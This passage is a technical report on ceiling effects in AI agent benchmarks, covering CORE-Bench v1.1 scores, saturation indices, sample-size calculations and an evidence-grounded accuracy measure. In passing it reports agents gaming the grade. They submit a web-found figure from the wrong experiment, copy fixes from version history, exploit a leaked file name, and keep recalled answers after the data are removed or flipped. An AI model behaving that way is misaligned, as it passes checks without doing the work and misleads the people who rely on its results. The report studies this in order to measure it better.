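# Ceiling effects in agent benchmarks and the use of conditional accuracy

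## Agents, benchmarks and success rates

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly uses a tool, reads the result and chooses a next step until it submits an answer or runs out of steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method for marking each attempt right or wrong. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to compare agents, usually by reporting each agent's success rate, the share of tasks it completes. Agents that reason quite differently can have nearly the same success rate. This happens most readily near 100%, where scores are too close together to distinguish agents, but it can also happen at lower scores. The crowding near 100% is called a ceiling effect, and a benchmark in that state is called saturated. One proposed remedy is conditional accuracy, the success rate among only those attempts that meet a stated condition, such as having required the ability being tested.

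### One task, from prompt to grade

CORE-Bench is a benchmark of computational reproducibility, which means getting a paper's results again by running its code on its data. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built it from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, after checking that each paper's code ran. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repaired and extended the hardest level to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. In one task, the agent must use a program written with the machine-learning library PyTorch to reproduce an AUC, a number that summarizes how well a classifier separates two classes.

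The agent starts with a prompt stating the question and a folder containing the paper's code, data and README file. It gets no recipe for setting up the software. It has to install the libraries, work out which command to run, run it, find the number in the output and write that number into a report file, which a grading program then checks. To prepare the answer key, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and computed a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of a further run should fall. An answer is correct if it falls inside the interval, and the agent must answer every question in a task correctly. The grade doesn't depend on how the agent got its numbers.

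When OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 attempted the AUC task through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, the paper's script crashed. The script loads its data with 16 parallel worker processes that communicate through special files. The operating system allows at most 108 bytes for the path to such a file, and the working folder was nested so deeply that the path exceeded this limit. The agent traced the crash to the limit, set the number of workers to zero, reran the script and submitted the correct AUC.

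A scaffold is the prompts, tools and control code wrapped around a model. Codex CLI is one example. An episode is one run of one agent on one task, from first action to submission or cut-off. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for an episode and either "scaffold" or "agent harness" for a scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues describe six episodes on the AUC task, from two models under four scaffolds.

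| Model | Scaffold | Course of the episode | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | The script crashes; the agent finds the path limit, sets workers to zero and reruns | Pass |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenCode | Same crash, same diagnosis, same repair | Pass |
| GPT-5.4 | CORE-Agent | The links to the data lead nowhere; the agent searches the web for the paper's results and submits an AUC from a different experimental condition | Fail |
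| Opus 4.6 | CORE-Agent | The links lead to the wrong folder; the agent repairs them, and sets workers to zero before any crash | Pass |
| Opus 4.6 | OpenCode | Same crash and repair, in half as many messages as GPT-5.4 needed under Codex CLI | Pass |
| Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | The agent finds the path limit, makes the repair and computes the right AUC, but time runs out before the harness collects the answer | Fail |

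Both models pass with one scaffold and fail with another, so a score measures the model and scaffold together. GPT-5.4, at its medium reasoning setting, passed 37 of the 39 tasks with Codex CLI and 20 with CORE-Agent.

### Raw accuracy, and why outcomes became the thing to score

The usual score is raw accuracy:

raw accuracy = correct episodes ÷ all episodes

The unit of measurement is the episode, one run of an agent on one task, because an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Siegel and colleagues ran CORE-Agent with the older GPT-4o three times on each of 45 hard tasks. The agent passed 29 of the 135 episodes, a raw accuracy of 21.5%. It solved 14 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times. In v1.1, the headline accuracies use one episode per task, so 37 passes out of 39 is 94.9%.

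The literature review in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) finds that success rate is the dominant measure of how well agents do their tasks, and that how an agent succeeded typically goes unreported. There are good reasons for this, since a program can check a number against an interval with very little compute, whereas the record of what an agent did is long. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 episodes across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than two dollars an episode. The logs came to 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 115,000 per episode, which is too much to read by hand. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, recommends automated benchmarks on similar grounds, as particularly useful to organizations short of time,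 expertise or resources.

Outcomes are also easier to check fairly than methods. Anyone can rerun a grading program and get the same mark. A grader that requires a certain sequence of steps will fail agents that found another valid route, and Anthropic advises against such graders for this reason. On the AUC task, for example, a rule requiring the agent to hit the crash, diagnose it and repair it would have failed Opus 4.6 under CORE-Agent, which never hit the crash. Percentage scores on the same tasks also make it possible to compare any two agents, however differently they work internally. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) grant most of this in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, writing that outcome-only scoring is "simple, scalable, and appears objective". They object that a single pass-or-fail result leaves out the actions, tool calls and reasoning that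 led to it.

### Three questions and one number

People use raw accuracy to answer at least three questions, and it suits them unequally well.

Raw accuracy is the right measure of whether an agent succeeded, provided the grader is sound. For example, an agent that computes the AUC but misses the deadline is of no use to someone who needs the result by then.

Inferring from these episodes whether an agent can do a kind of task can go wrong in either direction. An agent that fixes a software bug may, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, have copied the fix from the project's version history. An agent can also fail a task it is able to do. Opus 4.6 under Claude Code plainly could compute the AUC, but it ran into a 45-minute limit, while episodes under CORE-Agent had five hours. GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks under CORE-Agent but passed each of them under at least one other scaffold, so those failures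 are poor evidence about what the model can do. Generalizing from these 39 tasks to reproducibility as a whole requires a further inference, because CORE-Bench admits only papers with a README, a fairly simple command and code that runs in under 45 minutes, and many real papers have none of these. Nadgir and colleagues tested part of this inference with 19 tasks drawn mostly from other fields, chiefly engineering and physics. GPT-5.4 with Codex CLI, at the same setting, passed 17 of them (89.5%), which suggests that its skill carries over to new fields but leaves open whether it carries over to messier papers.

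Raw accuracy is weakest as a measure of how well an agent reasoned, because an agent can reason badly and still pass a task, and it then scores higher than one that reasoned well and failed.

### Reasoning quality

In the rest of this report, reasoning quality means how well an agent draws the right conclusion from the evidence it has, regardless of whether the episode ends in success. For example, an agent with a corrupted data file and no sign of the corruption may reason correctly and still reach a wrong number. A conclusion counts against an agent only when the agent's own evidence did not support it.

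In the two CORE-Agent episodes, both agents found that the links to the data were bad, but only Opus 4.6 concluded that they needed repair. It deleted the links and made new ones, while GPT-5.4 went to the web and submitted a figure from a different experiment. Judging what an agent inferred requires knowing what it had seen as well as what it did. For example, three of the four passing agents set the number of workers to zero after a crash that pointed to the cause, while the fourth made the same edit without having seen a crash. It may have foreseen the problem, or it may have made the edit out of something like habit and happened to be right.

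Changing the evidence and running the agent again can show whether its conclusion depends on that evidence. Suppose the script instead crashed because the disk was full, and the error message gave that as the cause. An agent that works from the message would free some space, while one with a fixed habit would still set the workers to zero, which would not fix the crash. If the conclusion stays the same when the decisive fact changes, it probably never depended on that fact.

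Many models write out their reasoning, but reading it is not enough to establish how they reached an answer. The written reasoning is itself an output of the model, and it can omit whatever produced the answer or justify an answer the model would have given anyway. Related evidence suggests that agents judge their own work poorly. Nadgir and colleagues had five agents state after each run how confident they were of success. Their average confidence was 32.1%, although they passed 93% of the time, and it fell as the number of failed commands rose, which had no bearing on whether they passed. This finding concerns confidence, not written reasoning, so it is only an indirect reason for caution. Kirgis and colleagues still value the reasoning text highly because an agent's intention often appears there before any action reflects it. Both points can be right, since the text is a good source of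 hypotheses about an agent, which can then be tested against its actions, the evidence it saw and its response to changed evidence.

### Two agents at 90%

In an invented example of the problem, a benchmark has 100 tasks. The answer to each task is a number, and each task's folder contains an old results file. In 80 routine tasks, the number in the old file is correct. In 10 others, it is out of date, and the agent has to infer this from other files and recompute the number. The last 10 tasks are broken because the benchmark's makers mistakenly copied an out-of-date number from the old file into the answer key.

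Agent A checks the evidence and recomputes when it should. Agent B copies the number in the old file every time.

| Kind of task | Tasks | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Needs real inference | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Broken | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 90 |

Agents A and B each have a raw accuracy of 90%, but A fails only on broken tasks, while B fails on every task that requires real inference. Raw accuracy cannot distinguish them, however carefully it is computed.

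The example is contrived. If no agent could pass the broken tasks, B would score 80% and the raw score would at least rank the two agents correctly. But broken tasks and equal scores from passing different tasks both occur in practice. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks in the original hard level of CORE-Bench, including one wrong answer key, and found 20 tasks whose answer an agent could get from files already in the folder. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% under both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two sets of results disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

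With the broken tasks excluded, A scores 100% and B scores 89%. On just the tasks that need inference, A scores 100% and B scores 0%. The second comparison shows a much larger gap, but it uses ten tasks, and someone has to know which ten they are.

### The older argument about aggregate scores

Before the current agent benchmarks appeared, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*, that a single aggregate score hides where a system succeeds and where it fails. In their leading example, a program that classified faces as male or female was also 90% accurate overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. They add that the total depends on the mix of cases as much as on the system. The same program is much more accurate when tested only on light-skinned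 faces, although its ability has not changed. Likewise, adding a hundred routine tasks to the invented benchmark raises both agents to 95% without changing how either of them reasons.

They recommend breaking results down by features that might affect performance and publishing the result for every test case so that others can make their own breakdowns. They cite an analysis that found only 4% of papers at top AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. They acknowledge that aggregates make quick comparison possible, and they warn that slicing data into small groups can produce differences that are due to chance. Where possible, they say, researchers should specify the important features in advance and correct for the number of comparisons.

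Agents are harder to score this way than the face classifier because an agent's actions partly determine what its episode contains. Photographs are grouped before a classifier sees them, and every classifier is tested on the same ones. Opus 4.6 under CORE-Agent set the number of workers to zero before the script could crash, so its episode, unlike those under Codex CLI and OpenCode, does not test whether the agent could have diagnosed the crash. A score for diagnosis alone would have to exclude that episode, so the agent's own action would affect which episodes were counted.

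## What a ceiling effect does to a comparison

Ceiling effects can occur with any measure that has a maximum value. If half a class gets full marks on an exam, for example, the teacher learns that those students know the material but not which of them knows it best. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, start from two dictionary definitions, one focused on scores bunching near the maximum, where a further influence can hardly raise them, and the other on the resulting loss of variation, which can cause trouble for some statistical analyses. In their simulations, stronger ceilings generally made estimates of the difference between groups more biased and less certain. Occasionally the result was worse, and an estimate became more biased and more certain at the same time.

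It can be hard to show that a ceiling explains a particular result. In 2008 the psychologist Schnall reported that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after seeing words about cleanliness. A replication found no difference, and Schnall objected that too many of its participants had chosen the top of the ten-point scale for a difference to show. Several researchers reanalyzed the data, and most concluded that the ceiling did not explain the failed replication. One simulated ratings with a similar ceiling and found that a standard test would still have detected the original effect 70 to 84% of the time. Scores crowded near the top are therefore only a reason to suspect a ceiling effect, and the next step is to work out how large a difference the measure could have detected.

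*SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) tests agents on 47 planning tasks in which they have to respect a user's preferences, such as taking no flights after 8 p.m. Adding examples of how the user had applied each preference in the past raised the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.094 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.029 for GPT-4o and 0.002 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But without them, Claude already had perfect scores on 35 of the 47 tasks and an average of 0.954, so no aid could have added more than 0.046. Its small gain could mean that stronger models don't need the examples, or that these tasks are too easy to show that they do.

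### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near its ceiling. If the top models are tied but still well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better model may still pull ahead.

To measure this, they compare the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the noise to be expected on a benchmark of n tasks:

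SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and near 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 "high" and from 0.9 "very high". Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92.

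The usual formula for the standard error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n instead because benchmark sizes vary so much that the largest would otherwise almost always count as unsaturated. This makes the index treat the 500 problems of MATH-500 as if there were about 22. With n in the formula, the MATH-500 index falls to 0.14, in the "low" range, even though the one-point gap is still within the margin of error. Across all 60 benchmarks, switching to n left only 18.3% in the same category but largely preserved their order (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

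The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it has no term for the distance to the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues class this as probable stagnation, but they base that judgment on the scores themselves. They also estimate the ceiling as the best score so far, which puts any tightly packed group of leaders near the ceiling almost by definition.

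SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, is a clearer example of agents tying below the ceiling. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compared its ten leading agents as of September 1, 2026. Their scores ran from 76% to 80%, and no two differed significantly. The comparison could detect a gap of about 6.3 points four times out of five, but the largest gap between agents next to each other in the ranking was 1.4 points. Together, the ten agents solved 91% of the tasks, so each failed many tasks that another solved.

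### Two kinds of ceiling

No agent can score above 100%, but defective tasks, such as those with wrong answer keys or missing data, can set a lower ceiling. In the invented benchmark, the defective tasks held agent A to 90%, so it appeared to have ten points of room for improvement even though it had no errors left to correct.

A ceiling below 100% is hard to recognize from scores alone. Five agents at 90% may all have reached the limit, or they may share a weakness that the next model will overcome. Telling which is true requires examining the tasks that all five fail. OpenAI has reported that some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject working solutions, and tasks that all agents fail make up 9% of that benchmark. Even if every one of those tasks were defective, the ceiling would be 91%, and the leading agents would still be at least 11 points below it.

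Defective tasks can keep the highest achievable score below 100%. Repairing them raises that limit, but agents may then reach the top of the scale. This happened with CORE-Bench, whose original hard level included four unsolvable tasks out of 45.

### CORE-Bench v1.1

After the repairs, Nadgir and colleagues ran 20 agents, counting each combination of model, scaffold and settings as a separate agent. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals, which give the range of underlying success rates compatible with a result and remain usable when the observed rate is near 100%.

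| Passed (of 39) | Accuracy | 95% interval | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 100% | 91.0–100% | Opus 4.6 with CORE-Agent |
| 38 | 97.4% | 86.8–99.5% | GPT-5.3-Codex, and GPT-5.4 at four settings, with Codex CLI |
| 37 | 94.9% | 83.1–98.6% | GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.4 at two settings, with Codex CLI |
| 36 | 92.3% | 79.7–97.3% | GPT-5.4 at two settings with Codex CLI; Opus 4.6 with Claude Code |
| 35 | 89.7% | 76.4–95.9% | Opus 4.5 with Claude Code |
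| 34 | 87.2% | 73.3–94.4% | GPT-5.1 with Codex CLI |
| 33 | 84.6% | 70.3–92.8% | GPT-5 with Codex CLI; GPT-5.4 with OpenCode |
| 32 | 82.1% | 67.3–91.0% | Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent; Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with OpenCode |
| 20 | 51.3% | 36.2–66.1% | GPT-5.4 with CORE-Agent |

Nadgir and colleagues write that four agents tie at 97.4%, but their results list five. The top five are indistinguishable by the criterion of Akhtar and colleagues, because the gap is 2.6 points and would have to exceed 12.4 to separate them. The same figures give a saturation index of about 0.85. The formula is unreliable here because it assigns a perfect score a standard error of zero, even though 39 passes don't guarantee a fortieth.

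A simpler check uses the fact that all the agents attempted the same tasks. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard one for such data, considers only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. Since Opus 4.6 with CORE-Agent passed every task, these are the tasks the other agent failed. If two agents were equally good, five disagreements would all favor the same agent 1 time in 16, and six would do so 1 time in 32. At the usual 5% threshold, the test can therefore distinguish the perfect score only from scores of 33 tasks or fewer. It can't distinguish it from the scores of thirteen other agents, including GPT-5.1 at 87.2%.

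Some of the differences in the table look like pure noise. For example, Codex CLI can let a model start several helper agents at once, and when Nadgir and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to one, three, six and nine helpers, it scored 94.9%, 97.4%, 92.3% and 97.4%, respectively.

Other measures still separated the agents. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Nadgir and colleagues also reran five of the Codex CLI agents five times each to measure reliability. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, both in which tasks it passed and in how many tokens it used. The link between accuracy and consistent grades is partly arithmetic, because an agent that fails one task per run can have different grades on at most two tasks between any two runs. High accuracy therefore pushes grade consistency toward its own ceiling,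 but it doesn't limit how much token use can vary.

The largest difference came from the scaffold. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 scored 44 points higher with Codex CLI than with CORE-Agent. A shortage of time can't explain this, because CORE-Agent had the longer time limit. Opus 4.6 got the only perfect score while running in CORE-Agent, so that scaffold isn't simply bad. GPT-5.4 exchanged about as many messages in the CORE-Agent episodes it failed as in those it passed (36.0 against 36.8 on average), and Nadgir and colleagues suspect that the scaffold limited its score more than the difficulty of the tasks did. Scores can also depend on the scaffold's version, as GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher with one release of Codex CLI than with a later one. So a benchmark can be saturated for one group of agents and still show large differences when the comparison includes others.

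### Keeping or replacing a saturated benchmark

When a benchmark saturates, its users often move to a harder successor. For example, they moved from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to MMLU-Pro. Nadgir and colleagues call this "retire-and-replace" and argue against doing it by default. People who want to use an agent need to know its cost and reliability, which a saturated benchmark can still measure. High scores also make it possible to find faults in the benchmark, because earlier agents often got stuck installing software and never reached the questions with wrong answers or easy shortcuts.

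The paper adds that once agents succeed at a task, the more useful question may be how much they help people. In a small randomized study, five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without an agent. Working alone took them about 2.1 times as long as working with the agent. The five were also authors of the paper, so they knew what was being tested. The study needed new papers and new sessions, so it supports measuring something else after saturation but not keeping the old tasks.

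The case for harder successors is that none of these measures can show whether the next model is more capable. An agent that has passed all 39 tasks can complete them faster or at lower cost, but its accuracy cannot rise. Nadgir and colleagues accept that replacement may suit developers, who want to compare accuracy. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that recent reports on leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, omit MMLU and MATH-500 and favor harder tests, though it cautions that developers may drop a benchmark for other reasons too.

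Replacing a benchmark also has drawbacks. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports that developers published with their flagship models and found that only a third of the agent results were comparable with those for the same company's previous flagship. The new benchmark may also saturate soon. Among the benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 42.9% of those less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

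How the successor is made harder also matters. Dong and colleagues tried raising the pass mark on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. With the median human contestant as the pass mark, the ten best recent models were tied. With the contest winner as the pass mark, they split into two groups, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every task. The higher pass mark shifted the range of ability that the benchmark could measure but did not widen it. Giving credit for how far a model exceeded the human score worked for both the older and the recent models. This method requires tasks with a quantity to improve, such as running time, rather than answers that are simply right or wrong. Dong and colleagues did not test adding new tasks, which is what most successors do.

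Using harder tasks is a more promising way to compare how well agents reason than measuring cost or reliability, provided that the difficulty comes from the reasoning the tasks require and not from problems such as slow downloads and obscure installation errors, which also lower scores.

### 95% against 98%

Suppose that every agent solves 80% of a benchmark's tasks. On the remaining 20%, agent A succeeds 75% of the time and agent B 90%. Their raw accuracies are then

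A: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 95%

B: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 98%

The easy tasks have diluted a gap of 15 points to 3. To find how many tasks each agent must attempt before the gap can be detected reliably, a standard approximation, which the software library *evalci* (2026) also uses, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] ÷ (p_B − p_A)²

Here p_A and p_B are the two success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, which reports a difference between equal agents one time in 20. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the test detects the real difference four times out of five. The squared sum is about 7.85, so

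all tasks: n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 585

hard tasks only: n = 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.0900) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 97

If one task in five is hard, each agent must attempt about 485 tasks to encounter 97 hard ones. Scoring only the hard tasks therefore reduces the number of attempts each agent needs from 585 to about 485, or by 17%. Reducing it to 97, a cut of five sixths, requires identifying the hard tasks in advance and running only those.

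Varying the share of hard tasks, with the same two agents, shows this more plainly.

| Share of hard tasks | A's raw accuracy | B's raw accuracy | Tasks needed per agent | Hard tasks among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.5% | 99% | 1,196 | 120 |
| 20% | 95% | 98% | 585 | 117 |
| 40% | 90% | 96% | 280 | 112 |
| 100% | 75% | 90% | 97 | 97 |

The total number of tasks varies twelvefold, while the number of hard tasks hardly changes. Easy tasks cost money to run and provide almost no information about which agent is better. This is also the statistical reason to build a harder successor to the benchmark.

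Even the 17% saving depends on the two agents attempting separate random samples of tasks. One agent may then draw more hard tasks than the other, which adds noise to the raw scores, and scoring only the hard tasks removes that noise. When both agents attempt the same tasks, this noise is absent. McNemar's test ignores every task that both agents pass, so it gives the same result with or without the easy tasks. Scoring only the hard tasks then widens the gap from 3 points to 15, which is a fairer picture of how the agents differ, but it adds no evidence that the difference is real.

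Using the same tasks for both agents does make the comparison more precise, without extra runs, when the agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it generally for this reason. In the most favorable case, A fails every hard task that B fails, and roughly 50 hard tasks are enough instead of 97.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that such a formula can also be used in reverse to find the smallest gap that a benchmark of fixed size can reliably detect. With 39 separate tasks per agent, the number in CORE-Bench v1.1, an agent at 97.4% could be reliably distinguished only from one at about 77% or below. Running each task 15 times would produce 585 episodes but give less precision than 585 different tasks, because repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same outcome.

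## How agents with the same score can reason differently

More tasks make a gap in accuracy easier to detect, but they don't help distinguish two agents that are right equally often for different reasons. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) looked for such differences among "AI scientists", agents that analyze research data and report a conclusion. They ran six agents on questions from BAISBench, a biology benchmark, and three answered every question correctly. They then altered the data behind each question and ran the agents again to see whether the answers changed.

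### Editing the data

Each BAISBench question is multiple-choice and comes with data from a published study that measured how active each gene was in individual cells. Before editing the data, Zhang and Li chose a reference statistic for each question, which they could calculate to identify the option the data support. For example, if the question asks which gene marks a certain type of cell, the statistic is a gene's average activity in those cells minus its average in all other cells, and the data support the gene with the highest value. Zhang and Li then made three more versions of the data files.

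| Version | Typical edit | What the data then support |
|---|---|---|
| Null | Shuffle the order of cells and genes; rename the donors | The same answer |
| Withdrawn | Delete the gene in question, or a group of cells needed for the comparison | No answer |
| Flipped | Swap the values of two genes | A different option |

Zhang and Li recomputed the statistic on every edited file and accepted an edit only if it produced the intended result. They also passed every version, including the original, through the same program to strip out traces of the edits. During development, one agent had discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file, and some files included summaries calculated from the original data.

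The agents had no internet access and got the same instructions for every version. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra ran in Codex CLI. Each of these five agents ran three times per version. The sixth, a biomedical agent called Biomni that used Sonnet 5, ran once per version.

### One question under every version

One question is which gene was used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The answer in the key is PECAM1, and the statistic gives the same answer. The withdrawn version lacks PECAM1. The flipped version swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 appears to mark the endothelial cells.

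The six agents produced 16 matched sets of episodes, each with one episode per version.

| Agent | Sets | Original | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a report that the data cannot decide | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 2 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Biomni | 10 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

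On the original data, every agent answered correctly every time. Only Haiku responded to both the swap and the deletion. In two sets, GPT-5.6-Terra followed the swap but ignored the deletion, which is consistent with choosing by elimination. The other three genes are well-known markers of other cells, so an agent can choose PECAM1 without measuring it. In the remaining eleven sets, the answer never changed, which is consistent with recalling it. Opus noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left", although its work on the original data had looked careful. Zhang and Li treat elimination and recall as descriptions of behavior, since nobody observed the agents' reasoning.

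### Evidence-grounded accuracy

To put a number on this, Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy, or EGA, as the share of matched sets in which the agent answers correctly on the original data, reacts when the evidence disappears and follows the evidence when it flips:

EGA = Pr[ a(E) = c and ( a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W) ) and a(F) = c′ ]

Here E, W and F are the original, withdrawn and flipped data, and a( ) is the agent's answer on each. The key is c, and c′ is the option that the flipped data support. flag(W) means the agent reports that the withdrawn data do not support an answer. On the tendon question, 3 of the 16 sets qualify, so EGA is 19%, although raw accuracy is 100%.

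The null version tests whether answers change merely because the files look different, and it is not part of the formula. The Claude agents gave the same answer after a null edit 98% of the time, as often as when they reran on the original files.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Flips followed | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
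| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not run | 67% | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |

On average, the three Claude Code agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time with only the question and a short background, so the data added just 12 percentage points. Their EGA was 41%. After a withdrawal, they still earned 77% of the available credit. In 35% of these episodes they reported that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those they still gave the original answer.

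Accuracy and EGA rank the agents in nearly opposite orders, disagreeing on the order of 9 of the 11 pairs that are not tied on either measure. Sonnet and GPT-5.6-Sol were always right but have the two lowest EGAs, while Haiku was the least accurate and has the highest EGA. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, is −0.54, which is not statistically significant with six agents. Part of Haiku's lead comes from cases where it changed its answer after a withdrawal without reporting that anything was missing. Under a strict version of EGA that requires such a report, all six agents score between 17% and 28%, though their order is still inverted relative to accuracy.

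Some of the gaps between agents are tiny. Sonnet's 31% and Opus's 35% differ by two matched sets out of 54. The three agents with perfect accuracy all have fairly low EGAs. The results are therefore stronger evidence about episodes than about agents. Episodes with identical grades on the original data often have different outcomes once the data change.

The sample is also small and selective. Only 22 of the 193 questions in this part of BAISBench could be decided by a single statistic, and Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the data did not support the official answer. The remaining 18 may be unusually easy to answer from memory, so 41% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

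### Hiding the gene names

An agent may keep its original answer because it can't analyze the new data or because it trusts what it already knows. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in the text and files of ten questions with a meaningless identifier. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing among four options. With data, it fell only from 94% to 91%, so the agents could still do the analysis. They followed flipped evidence in 93% of episodes, up from 58%, and their EGA rose from 39% to 69%.

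This is good evidence that the agents could read the data but had been letting prior knowledge override it. Prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation, because removing the gene names also removed other cues.

Hiding the names also casts doubt on Haiku's apparent advantage. Haiku followed 70% of flips when the names were visible, more than any of the other four agents in this experiment. With the names hidden, it followed the fewest, at 83% against 87 to 100% for the others. Its lead with visible names was probably due more to weaker knowledge of biology than to better use of the data.

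A wrong answer can likewise hide good use of evidence. In a synthetic genetics problem from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, the agent had to estimate a difference between two groups of samples. Opus answered 1.87, which was outside the permitted margin around the correct value of 2.40. When Zhang and Li swapped the two groups, it answered −1.87, correctly reversing the sign of its first estimate. It scored zero both times, as would an agent that had ignored the swap.

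### Why one episode cannot settle the question

Zhang and Li also argue that the original episode alone cannot show whether an answer depended on the data. In their proof sketch, they take the record of any episode (the agent's actions, observations and final answer) and suppose that two agents would both produce it on the original data. On flipped data, one would switch its answer and the other would keep it. Both agents are possible because behavior on one dataset doesn't determine behavior on another. Any score calculated from the record and the answer key must be the same for both, even though only one of them follows the evidence.

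The argument applies both to programs that check the final answer and to people or models that read the whole transcript. It doesn't apply to methods that examine the model's internal workings, which are not part of the record. Transcripts can still be useful, because the argument establishes only that two such agents could exist, and the contents of a transcript may make one far more probable than the other.

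Zhang and Li had a model grade transcripts using the original answer key. It scored an episode in which the agent's answer followed a flip in the data above one in which it didn't only 12% of the time. The figure rose to 83% when they told the model that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer. Both results are for flipped data, where knowledge and evidence point to different answers. Because they point to the same answer on the original data, a judge there has much less information about which one the agent relied on.

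EGA has the same limitation. Two agents could respond identically to one deletion and one swap but differently to some other edit, so a high EGA shows only that an agent responds to the edits that were tried.

Records of an agent's actions can still be used to answer narrower questions, such as whether it looked up the necessary facts before acting. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) checked this in *From Evidence to Action*, using tasks such as issuing refunds. An agent that reads the amount of one charge and then refunds another charge of the same amount fails, even if the refund was correct. Agents with nearly equal overall scores also performed differently on different types of task. GPT-5.6 with Codex succeeded in 65.4% of cases and Qwen3.8 with Qwen Code in 66.0%, but GPT-5.6 was 10.6 points ahead on tasks with several interdependent actions, and Qwen3.8 was 6.9 points ahead on tasks where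 the agent should investigate and then do nothing. Lin and colleagues accept that a record shows what information an agent had, but not what it relied on.

Agents that fail the same task can differ just as much. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul et al., 2026) scored agents against a checklist of recommended steps. On one research question, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini both gave wrong answers, but GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 and o3-mini scored 25. However, such a checklist measures compliance more than reasoning. For example, GPT-4.1 answered correctly but lost points for adding a few numbers without a calculator.

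### Joint and conditional measures

EGA is a joint measure, the share of all matched sets that meet several requirements together. A set that fails any requirement earns nothing but stays in the denominator. A conditional measure would instead divide by the correct answers alone and ask how many of those were grounded. The two are related by

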